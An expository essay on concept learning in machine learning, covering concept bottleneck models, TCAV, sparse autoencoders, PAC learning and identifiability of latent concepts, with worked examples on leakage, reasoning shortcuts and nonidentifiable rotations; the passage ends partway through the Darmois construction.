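# Correctness guarantees for concept learning: why general theory is missing and what identifiability could add

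## What is concept learning, and when is a learned concept correct?

Concept learning is a branch of machine learning that extracts human-understandable factors, such as "striped" or "refusal", from data or from the internals of trained models. A concept here is a factor that varies between examples and that a person could name or use. Researchers use concepts to explain a model's decisions and to correct or edit its behaviour. These uses depend on the learned concept matching its name, which most methods test but do not prove.

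*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) uses photographs of aquatic animals as an example. The class "shark" is associated with the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and the class "turtle" with "shell" and "ocean". "Lighting" varies between photographs regardless of the animal. A concept learning method receives only the pixels, and perhaps the name of the animal. It has to recover concepts such as "shell", "predator" and "lighting" from this input, and there has to be a way to tell whether it succeeded.

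### Three families of methods

The most direct way to teach a model concepts is to have people label them. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts the labelled concepts and then predicts the answer from them alone. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes the design as a set of detectors, each outputting the probability that one concept is present, followed by a front-end model that turns the concepts into a label. For a turtle photograph, the detectors might output 0.95 for "shell" and 0.04 for "predator", and the front end would compute "turtle" from those two numbers without access to the pixels. The design is attractive because a person can correct the detectors' mistakes. If the "shell" detector outputs 0.1 because seaweed covers the animal, a user can change the value to 1, and the front end recomputes its answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested such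 corrections with an oracle that supplies the true value of any concept on request.

Labels can also help to find a concept inside a network already trained for another purpose. A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that takes the network's activations (the numbers its internal units produce for an image) and predicts whether a shell is present. To find a concept activation vector, one similarly fits a linear classifier that separates the activations of images with shells from those of images without. The vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. TCAV then measures how the network's score for "turtle" responds to a small step in that direction. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, group TCAV with other "concept-based explainers", which match a network's internal space to a vocabulary of pre-trained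 concept detectors. The post-hoc concept bottleneck model is a hybrid that freezes an existing network and inserts a layer of concepts between its activations and the answer.

The remaining methods use no concept labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Let each row of a matrix A hold the activations for one image. Training searches for a dictionary D, whose rows are directions called atoms, and a matrix of codes Z, such that A ≈ ZD and each row of Z has at most K non-zero entries. A person names an atom only after training, by looking at the images that give it a large weight. If those images show turtles, the person might name the atom "shell". Work on disentangled representations has a similar aim, but usually learns a shorter list of coordinates, each of which should encode at most one of the factors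 behind the data. Under the definition that Marconato and colleagues adopt, a "shell" coordinate is disentangled if its value stays the same as long as the shell does, even when someone deliberately changes the lighting and everything else.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) points out that a concept bottleneck and an SAE both learn a set of directions in activation space and combine them with non-negative weights. These combinations form a cone, which the bottleneck selects using human labels and the SAE selects using reconstruction error and sparsity. The paper adds that reconstruction error does not single out one dictionary, since many dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well. Labels help choose among dictionaries, so a method that drops them needs another way to choose.

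### What the classical theory guarantees

Research on how people acquire concepts began in psychology, before these methods existed. In 1956 Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin published work on how people find the attributes that separate the members of a category from everything else. McGlynn's *Selection Strategies in Cooperative Group Concept Attainment* describes their task, which uses an array of cards that vary in attributes such as shape and colour. The experimenter picks a combination, such as "red triangle", and the subject has to work out what it is. With four attributes of three values each, there are 255 candidates. Each attribute either takes one of its three values or does not matter, which gives 4⁴ = 256 combinations, less the one in which nothing matters. Keeping track of them strains the memory, but the cards show every attribute, so a subject could list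 all the candidates before starting.

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) defines concept learning in computational terms. A machine has learned a concept once it has deduced a program that recognises instances of it, by any means other than explicit programming. The inputs are true-or-false variables. The learner can use a routine that returns random positive examples, drawn from whatever distribution occurs in nature, and an oracle that reports whether a given case is an instance.

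A class of concepts counts as learnable if one algorithm works for every concept in the class and every distribution. For an adjustable number h, the algorithm must output, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, a program that never accepts a non-instance and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the instances, weighted by how often they occur. The algorithm's running time may grow only polynomially in h, the size of the target program and the number of variables. With h = 100, for example, the algorithm has at least a 99 per cent chance of producing a turtle detector that accepts no sharks and misses at most one turtle in a hundred.

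Valiant uses an urn containing S types of marble in unknown proportions to explain how this guarantee can hold without knowing the distribution. He proves that after 2h(S + ln h) draws, with probability above 1 − 1/h, the types not yet drawn make up less than a fraction 1/h of the urn. For ten types and h = 100, this takes about 2,900 draws, whatever the proportions. However unusual the missing types are, they are rare enough to have little effect on the error.

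Later authors named this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, and they usually state it for labelled examples, allowing both false positives and false negatives. For any ε and δ above zero, given enough examples, the learner's error on new examples from the same distribution is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

This is a strong guarantee about prediction, but it does not cover hidden factors. The theory defines error as disagreement with a label, so it cannot bound errors about lighting if nobody labelled lighting. A guarantee for the "turtle" detector also implies nothing about which factors the detector relies on. Even for a labelled concept, the theory treats two programs as interchangeable when they agree on nearly all examples. Suppose the turtles in the collection almost always swim in bright shallows and the sharks in dark water. A program that measures brightness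 and labels the result "shell" might be wrong on one photograph in a hundred, which meets the guarantee with ε = 0.01. The program would be useless in an aquarium with uniform lamps, but this would not contradict the theorem, which covers only photographs drawn from the original distribution.

Valiant allowed the variables to be primitive inputs or concepts that the machine had learned earlier. He thought that if the learnable classes were as limited as his results suggested, a machine could learn complicated concepts only with a teacher to "identify, name, and sequence" the simpler ones it needed first. Methods that discover concepts without labels don't have a teacher to do this.

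### Hidden factors and identifiability

To state what such a method would have to achieve, theorists treat concepts as hidden causes of the data. Each photograph x comes from a list of concept values z = (z₁, …, zₙ) through an unknown mixing function f:

x = f(z)

In the example, z holds values for concepts such as "shell", "predator" and "lighting", and the mixing function f stands for everything that turns those values into pixels. Zheng and colleagues require f to be smooth and smoothly invertible on the images it can produce, so two different settings of the concepts never give the same photograph. Recovering the concepts then means inverting f, but nobody observes f or z. A different mixing function, applied to different concepts, may produce the same photographs in the same proportions.

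*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a small example of this. The example is abstract and, unlike x = f(z), allows chance in the mixing, but its numbers can be applied to the photographs. Suppose half of all photographs are bright and half are dark. In one model, brightness depends on the time of day. Three quarters of the photographs are taken during the day, and two thirds of those are bright, while every night photograph is dark, so 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of all photographs are bright. In another model, brightness depends only on a lamp, which is on in half of the photographs. Both models predict the same proportion of bright photographs, so more photographs cannot decide between them. Yet for a dark photograph, the time-of-day model gives even odds of day and night, while the lamp model gives "lamp off" with certainty.

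Identifiability excludes such cases. It holds when every model in a stated class that fits the data distribution has the same latent variables (the unobserved quantities behind the data), up to stated harmless changes. Assumptions must narrow the class, because the latent variables cannot, in general, be recovered without labels or further assumptions. A theorem must also state which changes it allows, because some changes do considerable harm.

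Suppose the two concepts are shell size z₁ and light level z₂, and a method learns the coordinates ẑ₁ and ẑ₂. Under *element-wise* identifiability, the method recovers each concept separately, up to reordering and an invertible rescaling of each. It might return ẑ₁ = 2z₂ + 5 and ẑ₂ = z₁³. The order is swapped and the scales have changed, but ẑ₁ depends only on light level and ẑ₂ only on shell size.

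*Linear* identifiability allows the learned representation to differ from the true one by a single invertible linear map applied to the whole representation. For example, the method could return ẑ₁ = z₁ + z₂ and ẑ₂ = z₁ − z₂. No information is lost, since (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂)/2 recovers the shell size z₁. But ẑ₁ mixes shell size with brightness, so a large shell in dim light (z₁ = 3, z₂ = 1) and a small shell in bright light (z₁ = 1, z₂ = 3) both give ẑ₁ = 4, and increasing ẑ₁ alone to enlarge the shell also brightens the light.

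*Block-wise* identifiability separates groups of concepts from each other but may leave the concepts within a group mixed. Suppose shell size z₁ and shell colour z₃ form one block, and light is outside it. A method might return z₁ + z₃³ and z₁ − z₃³ for the block. Neither coordinate depends on light, but both mix size and colour.

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) proves that element-wise identifiability implies block-wise identifiability; element-wise is the special case with one concept per block. Linear identifiability neither implies element-wise identifiability nor follows from it. The cube of the shell size is acceptable element-wise but is not a linear function of shell size, while the sum of shell and light is acceptable linearly but mixes two concepts. Some theorems allow both kinds of ambiguity. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear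 ICA* (2019), a paper on unmixing signals that have passed through a nonlinear function, recovers the latent variables up to a separate transformation of each and then a linear map over all of them. If we exclude, roughly speaking, distributions in which only the mean shifts, the linear map often reduces to a reordering.

The difference matters in practice because someone usually has to name the coordinates afterwards. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) discusses a network that learns to add handwritten digits. If the network has only shuffled the digits, for example by always outputting 8 for 4, a person can compare its outputs with labelled digits and write down the translation. No translation exists if it outputs 6 for two different digits. Naming works only when the learned concepts match the true ones up to a reordering and an invertible map of each, which is the element-wise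 grade. A coordinate that holds shell plus light also fails, because no single name in the list fits it.

### Four things "correct" can mean

People who call a learned concept correct often mean that it predicts well, either because the front end gets the animal right or because the "shell" score agrees with human labels. Getting the animal right constrains the concepts only weakly. A linear front end that weighs shell and light can produce exactly the same outputs from their sum and their difference if its weights are adjusted. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines a faithful concept layer as one that minimises expected error on the concepts themselves, over the true distribution of images and concepts, and argues that accuracy on the final answer does not imply this.

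Agreement with concept labels is a better test, but it is still incomplete. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) points out that even after training on concept labels, a learned concept can encode information unrelated to its intended meaning, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose the "shell" detector outputs 0.95 for turtles in bright light and 0.85 for turtles in dim light. With a threshold of 0.5 it is right every time, but its outputs still pass information about the lighting to the front end. Marconato and colleagues consider concept accuracy insufficient for this reason. In an experiment in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, accuracy was also not enough to identify which bottleneck a user could rely on for corrections. Some models gained less than others from corrected concept values, although their task and concept accuracy had been similar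 before any correction.

Another meaning of "correct" is that training finds the same concept again. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, call this statistical identifiability. Fix the data, the model and the loss, and consider all the parameter settings that minimise the expected loss. Each setting gives a representation r, a function from inputs to coordinates. Statistical identifiability up to a set H of simple transformations means that for any two of these representations, r₁ = h∘r₂ for some h in H. The set H might contain all invertible linear maps, or only reorderings and sign flips, so the grades carry over. (The full definition also tolerates a small error, which matters for theorems about imperfect models.)

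SAEs have trouble meeting this requirement. Squires and Ravikumar cite work in which the same SAE, trained from different random seeds, recovered very different concepts from the same data. They conclude that this affects model editing, because an edit to a concept acts on the model only through the map between concepts and activations. If that map changes with the seed, the same edit changes the model in a different way.

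However, a repeatable method can still be wrong, since it could return shell plus light on every run. Nelson and colleagues use the term structural identifiability to mean that the representation matches some hidden component u of the process that produced the data, so every minimiser r must satisfy h∘r = u for some h in H. With no error allowed, structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If h₁∘r₁ = u and h₂∘r₂ = u, then r₁ = h₁⁻¹∘h₂∘r₂, and h₁⁻¹∘h₂ is in H because H is a group. The converse is false, and the shell-plus-light method is a counterexample when H contains only reorderings and sign flips. A researcher can look for failures of repeatability by training the model twice and comparing the results. Measuring a match with u requires knowing u, which is hidden by assumption, so direct checks need data whose factors the experimenter set or recorded.

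Finally, "correct" can mean that the concept matches what a person means by the word. A concept can perfectly match a factor behind the data and still not match that meaning. For example, the thickness of a turtle's carapace may be a factor in how the photographs look, but a child also uses "shell" for snails and crabs. Marconato and colleagues argue that interpretability depends on the audience. An explanation for a doctor may need the notion "intraepithelial", which the patient would not understand. They define alignment as a relation between a machine's representation and a particular person's vocabulary, and hold that it is strictly stronger than disentanglement.

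An identifiability theorem can show that a method recovers an underlying factor, but linking that factor to the concept a person has a word for requires something more. *GlanceNets* (2022) explicitly assumes that the user understands some of the generative factors and that these can stand in for the user's own concepts. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* likewise assumes that the hidden causal variables correspond to the concepts of interest, and it learns the map from representation to concepts from a small number of labels. Rocchi and colleagues use labels only as a partial check on SAEs. If a few dictionary atoms combine, with non-negative weights, into the direction that a concept bottleneck learned for "shell", they count this as evidence for the dictionary. They do not treat the labelled direction as ground truth, because it reflects the choices and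 biases of whoever did the labelling.

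## What has concept learning achieved, and what do the results leave open?

Concept learning has done well on tests of usefulness. Zheng and colleagues list explanation, decision-making and scientific discovery, particularly in healthcare, among the areas where extracted concepts have helped. The tests measure, for example, how much a correction reduces a model's error or how many chess puzzles people solve. A high score is good evidence that a set of concepts is correct only if wrong concepts would have scored lower, and on many of these tests some wrong concepts would have scored just as well.

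### Correcting a model's concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues trained bottlenecks on two tasks. One was grading knee arthritis from x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was classifying photographs of birds into 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as whether the wing is black.

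The team compared several ways of training the two halves of the model. In an independent bottleneck, the front end learns from the true concept values. In a sequential bottleneck, it learns from the values that the detectors predict. A joint bottleneck trains both halves together by minimising

error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts,

so a small λ lets the detectors drift away from their concepts whenever this improves the answer.

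The concept layer did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. The joint and sequential bottlenecks had a root-mean-square error of 0.418 (roughly, the typical distance from the true grade), against 0.441 for an ordinary network that ignored the concepts. The bottlenecks were less accurate than the ordinary network at identifying birds. The ordinary network misidentified 17.5 per cent of the birds, the joint bottleneck 19.9 per cent, and the other two bottlenecks about 24 per cent.

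Koh and colleagues then simulated an expert who corrects the detectors. Supplying the true values of just two x-ray concepts cut the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. This improvement is useful and shows that the front end responds to concept values broadly as intended. But the test was favourable, because radiologists use these clinical findings directly when they assign the grade, so the true values contain much of what defines the answer. The bird test was favourable too, because the simulated expert never made a mistake and the team had used majority voting to give every bird of a species the same attributes.

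Koh and colleagues also tested their models on birds against unfamiliar backgrounds. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, giving each species one kind of scene in training and a different kind at test time. The black-billed cuckoo, for example, moved from a forest path to a coffee shop. The ordinary network got 62.7 per cent of the birds wrong, while the bottleneck models got between 48.2 and 49.6 per cent wrong. Koh and colleagues suggest that because several species share each attribute, a detector for black wings trains on black wings against many backgrounds. This result is better evidence about the concepts than accuracy on familiar photographs, because a detector that relied on the scenery would have done badly. But the experiment covers only one kind of change, and they do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

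Newer designs also respond to corrections. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the bottleneck is a written caption, from which a text classifier predicts the class. The experimenters took test images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong and added the top-ranked concept for the image's true class to each caption. On a dataset of flower photographs, accuracy rose from 60.6 to 72.8 per cent, and the gains across datasets ranged from 12.2 to 13.8 points. The classifier clearly uses concepts in the text. However, the experimenters had to know the right class to choose the concept, so the test measures how much a hint about the right class improves the classifier's accuracy. The gain could be the same even if the original captions described the images badly.

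### Measuring what a network responds to

A bottleneck needs concept labels during training. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to study networks that had already been through training, and introduced the concept activation vectors and the TCAV test for this purpose. For a concept vector v and an image x, they compute

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

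where f(x) is the list of activations in one layer and h is the network's score for a class, computed from those activations. S(x) is positive if a small step towards the concept raises the class score. The TCAV score is the fraction of images in the class for which this happens. If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90 out of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, against different batches of random images, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

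They also built a case in which they roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions in photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, so that a network could learn to recognise a cab from either the picture or the word "cab". The researchers trained four networks on data with different proportions of wrong captions, then tested each network on images with no captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have used the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, what a network relied on depended on the proportion of wrong captions in its training data. The TCAV scores closely matched both patterns.

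Fifty people tried to answer the same question from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. They picked the more important of the two concepts 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

TCAV was also useful in a medical case. A network that grades diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate, and TCAV showed that the network's score for "mild" was sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease. The doctor who reviewed the result said she would like to tell the model to give this sign less weight.

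These results show that TCAV can detect a network's sensitivity to a direction, and that the direction is often close enough to the concept to explain a mistake. But the direction may also contain other concepts. When Kim and colleagues ranked images of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, which they suggest may relate to the suits and ties that a CEO wears. If so, a class that depends on suits could get a high score for "CEO". The significance test would not detect this error, because a vector that mixes "CEO" with "suit" can give the same result in all 500 runs.

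The network may also represent a concept poorly. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to their ordinary x-ray network, the average correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.72, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck model. They add that even when a probe is accurate, it is unclear how to change the activations to alter only that concept.

### Teaching new concepts to chess grandmasters

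Bottlenecks and concept vectors start from concepts that people already have. Researchers have also looked for new ones in AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that taught itself chess. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's representations, although the network had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, then searched the system for concepts that human players lacked.

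AlphaZero plans by searching a tree of possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the line of play that it preferred and an inferior line from the same tree. They looked for a vector v whose product with the activations was higher along the preferred line, move by move:

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every move t,

where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the better and worse lines. The method favours vectors with few non-zero entries, on the grounds that a concept should contain no irrelevant information.

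The next filter tested whether a concept could be taught, and it removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final system in positions where the concept applied. It trained on some of these positions and was then tested on others. A second filter kept a vector only if activations from AlphaZero's own games reconstructed it better than activations from human games did. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than one in fifty of the original set.

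Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted puzzles based on 13 of the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, by one to five puzzles. Performance rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

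The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. If each concept is one observation, though, their counts of eight rises and two falls, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain could still be more than two standard errors above zero, but it is less certain than the reported standard error implies.

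The study also leaves open what the grandmasters learned. Student networks trained on positions chosen for a concept improved much more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the study had no such comparison group for the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have primed the grandmasters to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general, though they think players of this strength are less susceptible to priming. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

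I think it is fair to conclude from the network experiment that the selected positions have something teachable in common.

The experiment does not show that the vector is the only description of what the examples share, since other vectors could satisfy the same inequalities. After going through two puzzles for one concept, Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be clear exactly what the examples have in common from AlphaZero's perspective.

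### Reading and steering language models

In language models, the main achievements have been scale and control. By mid-2024, SAEs could extract features from models with billions of parameters (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to its activations. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites steering vectors that make a model refuse requests and probes that accurately predict whether a statement is true.

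Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate the limits of such results. Suppose the activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse a prompt. This does not show that the layer causes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else, such as the presence of a violent word, that affects both the activations and the refusal.

A change in the refusal rate when the vector is added is stronger evidence. It shows that the vector gives control over refusal on the prompts tested, which is useful whatever the vector represents. But the vector may combine several concepts, and other vectors may work equally well. The test also does not show that the model normally uses this direction when it refuses, or that the control will extend to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). Even when a probe is highly accurate, steering along the same direction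 may not reliably change behaviour, as in cases cited by Joshi and colleagues.

### How extra information leaks through a concept

Concept leakage can make a bottleneck more accurate while making its concepts less trustworthy. Suppose a joint bottleneck has to tell green turtles from loggerheads, and its only concept is "shell". Both species have shells, so the concept should not help. But the detector can output 0.9 for every green turtle and 0.8 for every loggerhead, and the front end can identify the species by checking whether the output is above 0.85.

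A user looking at a loggerhead sees an obvious shell and changes 0.8 to 1. The correction is accurate, but it erases the hidden signal, so the front end wrongly switches its answer to "green turtle".

Koh and colleagues observed an effect of this kind on the x-rays. They trained a joint bottleneck with λ = 0.01, which weighted errors in the answer far more than errors in the concepts. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the error in the answer went up slightly. They attribute this to a concept layer that was poorly aligned with the true concepts.

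The bird models are a less clear case. The joint bottleneck was more accurate than the sequential one (19.9 against 24.3 per cent error), and both had a concept error of about 3 per cent. Yet corrections did not improve the joint model. Leakage would explain this, but so might the way the team inserted the corrections. The front end took unbounded scores as input, so the team had to pick an extreme score to stand for "present" or "absent". When they gave the front end probabilities instead, corrections worked better, though the error before any correction rose to 22.4 per cent.

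The bird labels also assign the same attributes to every bird of a species, so a detector could recognise a crow by its beak and output "black wings" without using the wings. Its concept accuracy would be perfect as long as it recognised crows.

One remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1. In the turtle example, 0.8 and 0.9 would both become 1, so the difference between them could no longer carry information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) compared such "hard" bottlenecks with models that keep graded values but are penalised during training for excess information in the concept layer. The hard bottlenecks started with far lower accuracy than the penalised models and improved much more slowly when the user corrected only a few concepts. The penalised models became more accurate with each additional group of corrected concepts.

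The paper reasonably presents this steady rise as a sign of minimal leakage, but the evidence is indirect. If a detector makes many ordinary mistakes, correcting them can raise accuracy more than erasing leaked information lowers it, so accuracy can rise despite the leakage.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A model can also get every answer right with concepts that are plainly wrong, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Let c₁ be 1 if a photograph shows a shell and c₂ be 1 if the light is bright. Suppose the label y is 1 when exactly one of these holds, so that y = c₁ XOR c₂. The model knows this rule and trains on labels for y, with no labels for the concepts. Consider what happens if both detectors are backwards:

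| True concepts (c₁, c₂) | True label | Model's concepts | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The model predicts every label correctly and every concept incorrectly. More photographs of the same kind cannot help, because the reversed detectors will produce the correct labels for those too. The fault appears when someone intervenes. For a turtle in dim light, the true concepts are (1, 0), but the model predicts (0, 1). If a user corrects only the shell, the concepts become (1, 1) and the label changes from right to wrong.

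If each of the two detectors receives only its own concept, it can be right, reversed, always 0 or always 1, which gives 16 possible pairs. Two of these pairs reproduce every label, one with both detectors right and one with both reversed. A single photograph with a label for "shell" is then enough to choose between them.

The situation is worse if the detectors can use the whole image. They can then assign either (0, 0) or (1, 1) to a photograph with concepts (0, 0) without affecting the label, and they have two such options for each of the other three combinations. Of the 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign concepts that get every label right, only one is correct. A photograph labelled with its concepts now determines the assignment only for its own combination, so ruling out all 15 alternatives takes one such photograph for each of the four combinations.

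How serious the problem is depends on the rule and the data. Suppose the rule is "shell AND bright light", and each detector again receives only its own concept. If all four combinations occur in the data, only the correct pair of detectors reproduces the labels. But if every photograph has either both concepts or neither, three pairs do, including two in which one detector outputs 1 for every photograph and the other alone determines the label. This correlation in the data brings the shortcut back even though the model and the rule are unchanged.

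### Random networks and changed data

Researchers usually have no labels to check SAE features against, so they often score a feature by how well a description fits it. In automated interpretability, a language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a description, such as "mentions of turtles". The score measures how well this description predicts which new passages will activate the feature.

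Joshi and colleagues cite *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) as evidence that automated interpretability scores can be high even on random structure. Transformers are the networks behind most language models, and one with random weights has learned nothing.

This may be because a random network still processes the same word in a consistent way. Passages about turtles share words, so their activations share features that an SAE can detect. The description "mentions of turtles" would then be accurate, but it would describe a regularity in the text rather than anything the network learned. Saliency maps had a similar problem. Kim and colleagues mention work in which the maps for randomised networks resembled those for trained ones.

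A high score on its own is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the feature, although the features of trained models can still be meaningful. Comparing the score with that of the same network before training would show how much of it comes from the text and the architecture.

Researchers can also test features by changing the data distribution. In a study by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), probes that predicted labels from SAE features failed under such a change. Joshi and colleagues argue that the training distribution did not constrain the representation enough to determine which features should carry over. They conclude that researchers should improve how they constrain and evaluate SAEs rather than discard them.

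Probes on raw activations can also fail under new conditions, so this failure alone does not show that SAE features are worse than the alternatives. But a feature that matched the labelled concept exactly would have kept predicting it, so the SAE features evidently performed well on the original data without an exact match.

### Several sets of concepts with the same score

The same thing has happened in each of these cases: more than one set of concepts satisfies the test. For reconstruction error, the alternatives are easy to write down. Let an encoder r turn an input x into codes r(x), and let a decoder q turn the codes back into an approximation of x. Take any invertible map a, apply its inverse after the encoder, and apply a itself before the decoder. The two cancel:

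q(a(a⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x)).

The reconstruction is identical, but the codes are now a⁻¹(r(x)). If the original codes had one coordinate for speech and another for music, the new ones can mix the two. Joshi and colleagues point out that the names given to coordinates are therefore unstable, since an equally good solution would need different names. Requiring the codes to be sparse excludes many of these maps, but several sparse solutions can still score about equally well.

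Whether this matters depends on the use. A hospital that wants fewer grading errors on similar x-rays can choose the bottleneck with the best measured results after correction, even if other concepts would have done equally well. But when someone wants to edit one concept without changing the others, or to rely on a concept in untested conditions, two solutions with the same score can behave differently, and the score can't be used to choose between them.

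Combining tests rules out more solutions. A single correction exposes the reversed XOR detectors, which label accuracy cannot detect. In this example, we can also list every remaining candidate and work out which labels would eliminate it. Nobody has such a list for an SAE trained on a language model, so we cannot tell how many alternatives remain after it passes another test.

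## Why is there no general theory of concept learning?

A general theory of concept learning would specify when a method has found the right concepts, for any data and any kind of concept. There are two obstacles to such a theory. Without further assumptions, many sets of concepts fit unlabelled data equally well, however much data we collect. Researchers also use "concept" for different mathematical objects, so a theorem about one usually implies nothing about the others.

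### Rotating two concepts

Two concepts are enough to show why the data leave a choice. Let z₁ be the size of the shell in a photograph and z₂ the light level, each measured in standard deviations above or below its average. Suppose the two are independent and each follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). The probability density of a pair of values is then proportional to

exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

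By Pythagoras, z₁² + z₂² is the squared distance of the point (z₁, z₂) from the centre. The density depends only on this distance, so it looks the same from every angle. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees to get new coordinates:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Rotation preserves distance, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent Gaussians with the same spread as before, but each combines the two concepts.

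The photographs don't reveal the rotation either. If the mixing function first rotates u back to z, the model with blended concepts reproduces the data exactly. A method that assumes only that there are two independent Gaussian concepts therefore has no basis for choosing between the two models. Every other rotation angle gives another such model, so there are infinitely many.

Statisticians met this problem decades ago in factor analysis, which explains a set of measurements as linear mixtures of hidden factors. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives an intuitive reason for it. Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so Gaussian data contain no other information about the mixture, and there are too few covariances to determine it. With ten factors and ten measurements, the mixing matrix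 has 100 unknown entries, but the data supply only 55 distinct variances and covariances.

### Why other distributions do not help

Other distributions avoid the problem when the mixing is linear, because they lack the Gaussian's symmetry. Suppose shell size and light level are both uniform, so that the points (z₁, z₂) fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond. At the top corner, where u₂ is largest, u₁ can only be zero. So u₁ depends on u₂, and a method that looks for independent coordinates can reject the rotation.

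Independent component analysis (ICA) finds the original components by looking for the least Gaussian combinations of the measurements. As Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, this works because a sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves are. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) states that linear ICA is guaranteed to recover the components up to order and scale, provided that at most one of them is Gaussian.

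Pixels, however, do not depend linearly on the size of a shell. Once the mixing function can bend as well as stretch, the advantage disappears, because a separate transformation of each concept can give it any distribution, including a Gaussian one. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) gives this as the reason why non-Gaussianity no longer helps. We can convert each concept to a Gaussian, rotate the Gaussians, and convert the results back:

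a(z) = F⁻¹(Φ(R Φ⁻¹(F(z)))).

Here F replaces each concept value with its percentile, Φ⁻¹ turns a percentile into the corresponding Gaussian value, and R is the rotation. The outer two functions undo the inner two.

Suppose shell size and light level are uniform between 0 and 1, and a photograph has z = (0.9, 0.5). Converting these to Gaussian values gives 1.28 and 0. A 45-degree rotation turns them into 0.91 and 0.91, and converting back gives (0.82, 0.82). If the shell size drops to 0.1 and the light stays at 0.5, the new coordinates become (0.18, 0.18), so changing only the shell size changes both coordinates. But across the whole collection, the new coordinates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, like the original concepts. This map sends the square onto itself, whereas the linear rotation turned it into a diamond, so the test that exposed the linear rotation can't detect this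 one.

### Independent components from any data

Unlike the construction above, which starts from the true concepts, the Darmois construction starts from the data, and it produces independent "concepts" whatever the data are. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen used it in 1999 to show that nonlinear ICA is far from having a unique solution.

Take two measurements x₁ and x₂ from each photograph. The first new coordinate is the percentile of x₁ among all photographs. The second is the percentile of x₂ among the photographs that have the same x₁:

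u₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁) and u₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

Percentiles are always uniform, so u₂ is uniform within every group of photographs that share a value of x₁. Knowing x₁ therefore gives no information about u₂, and the two coordinates are independent. The same method extends to more measurements by taking the percentile of each one given all the earlier ones.

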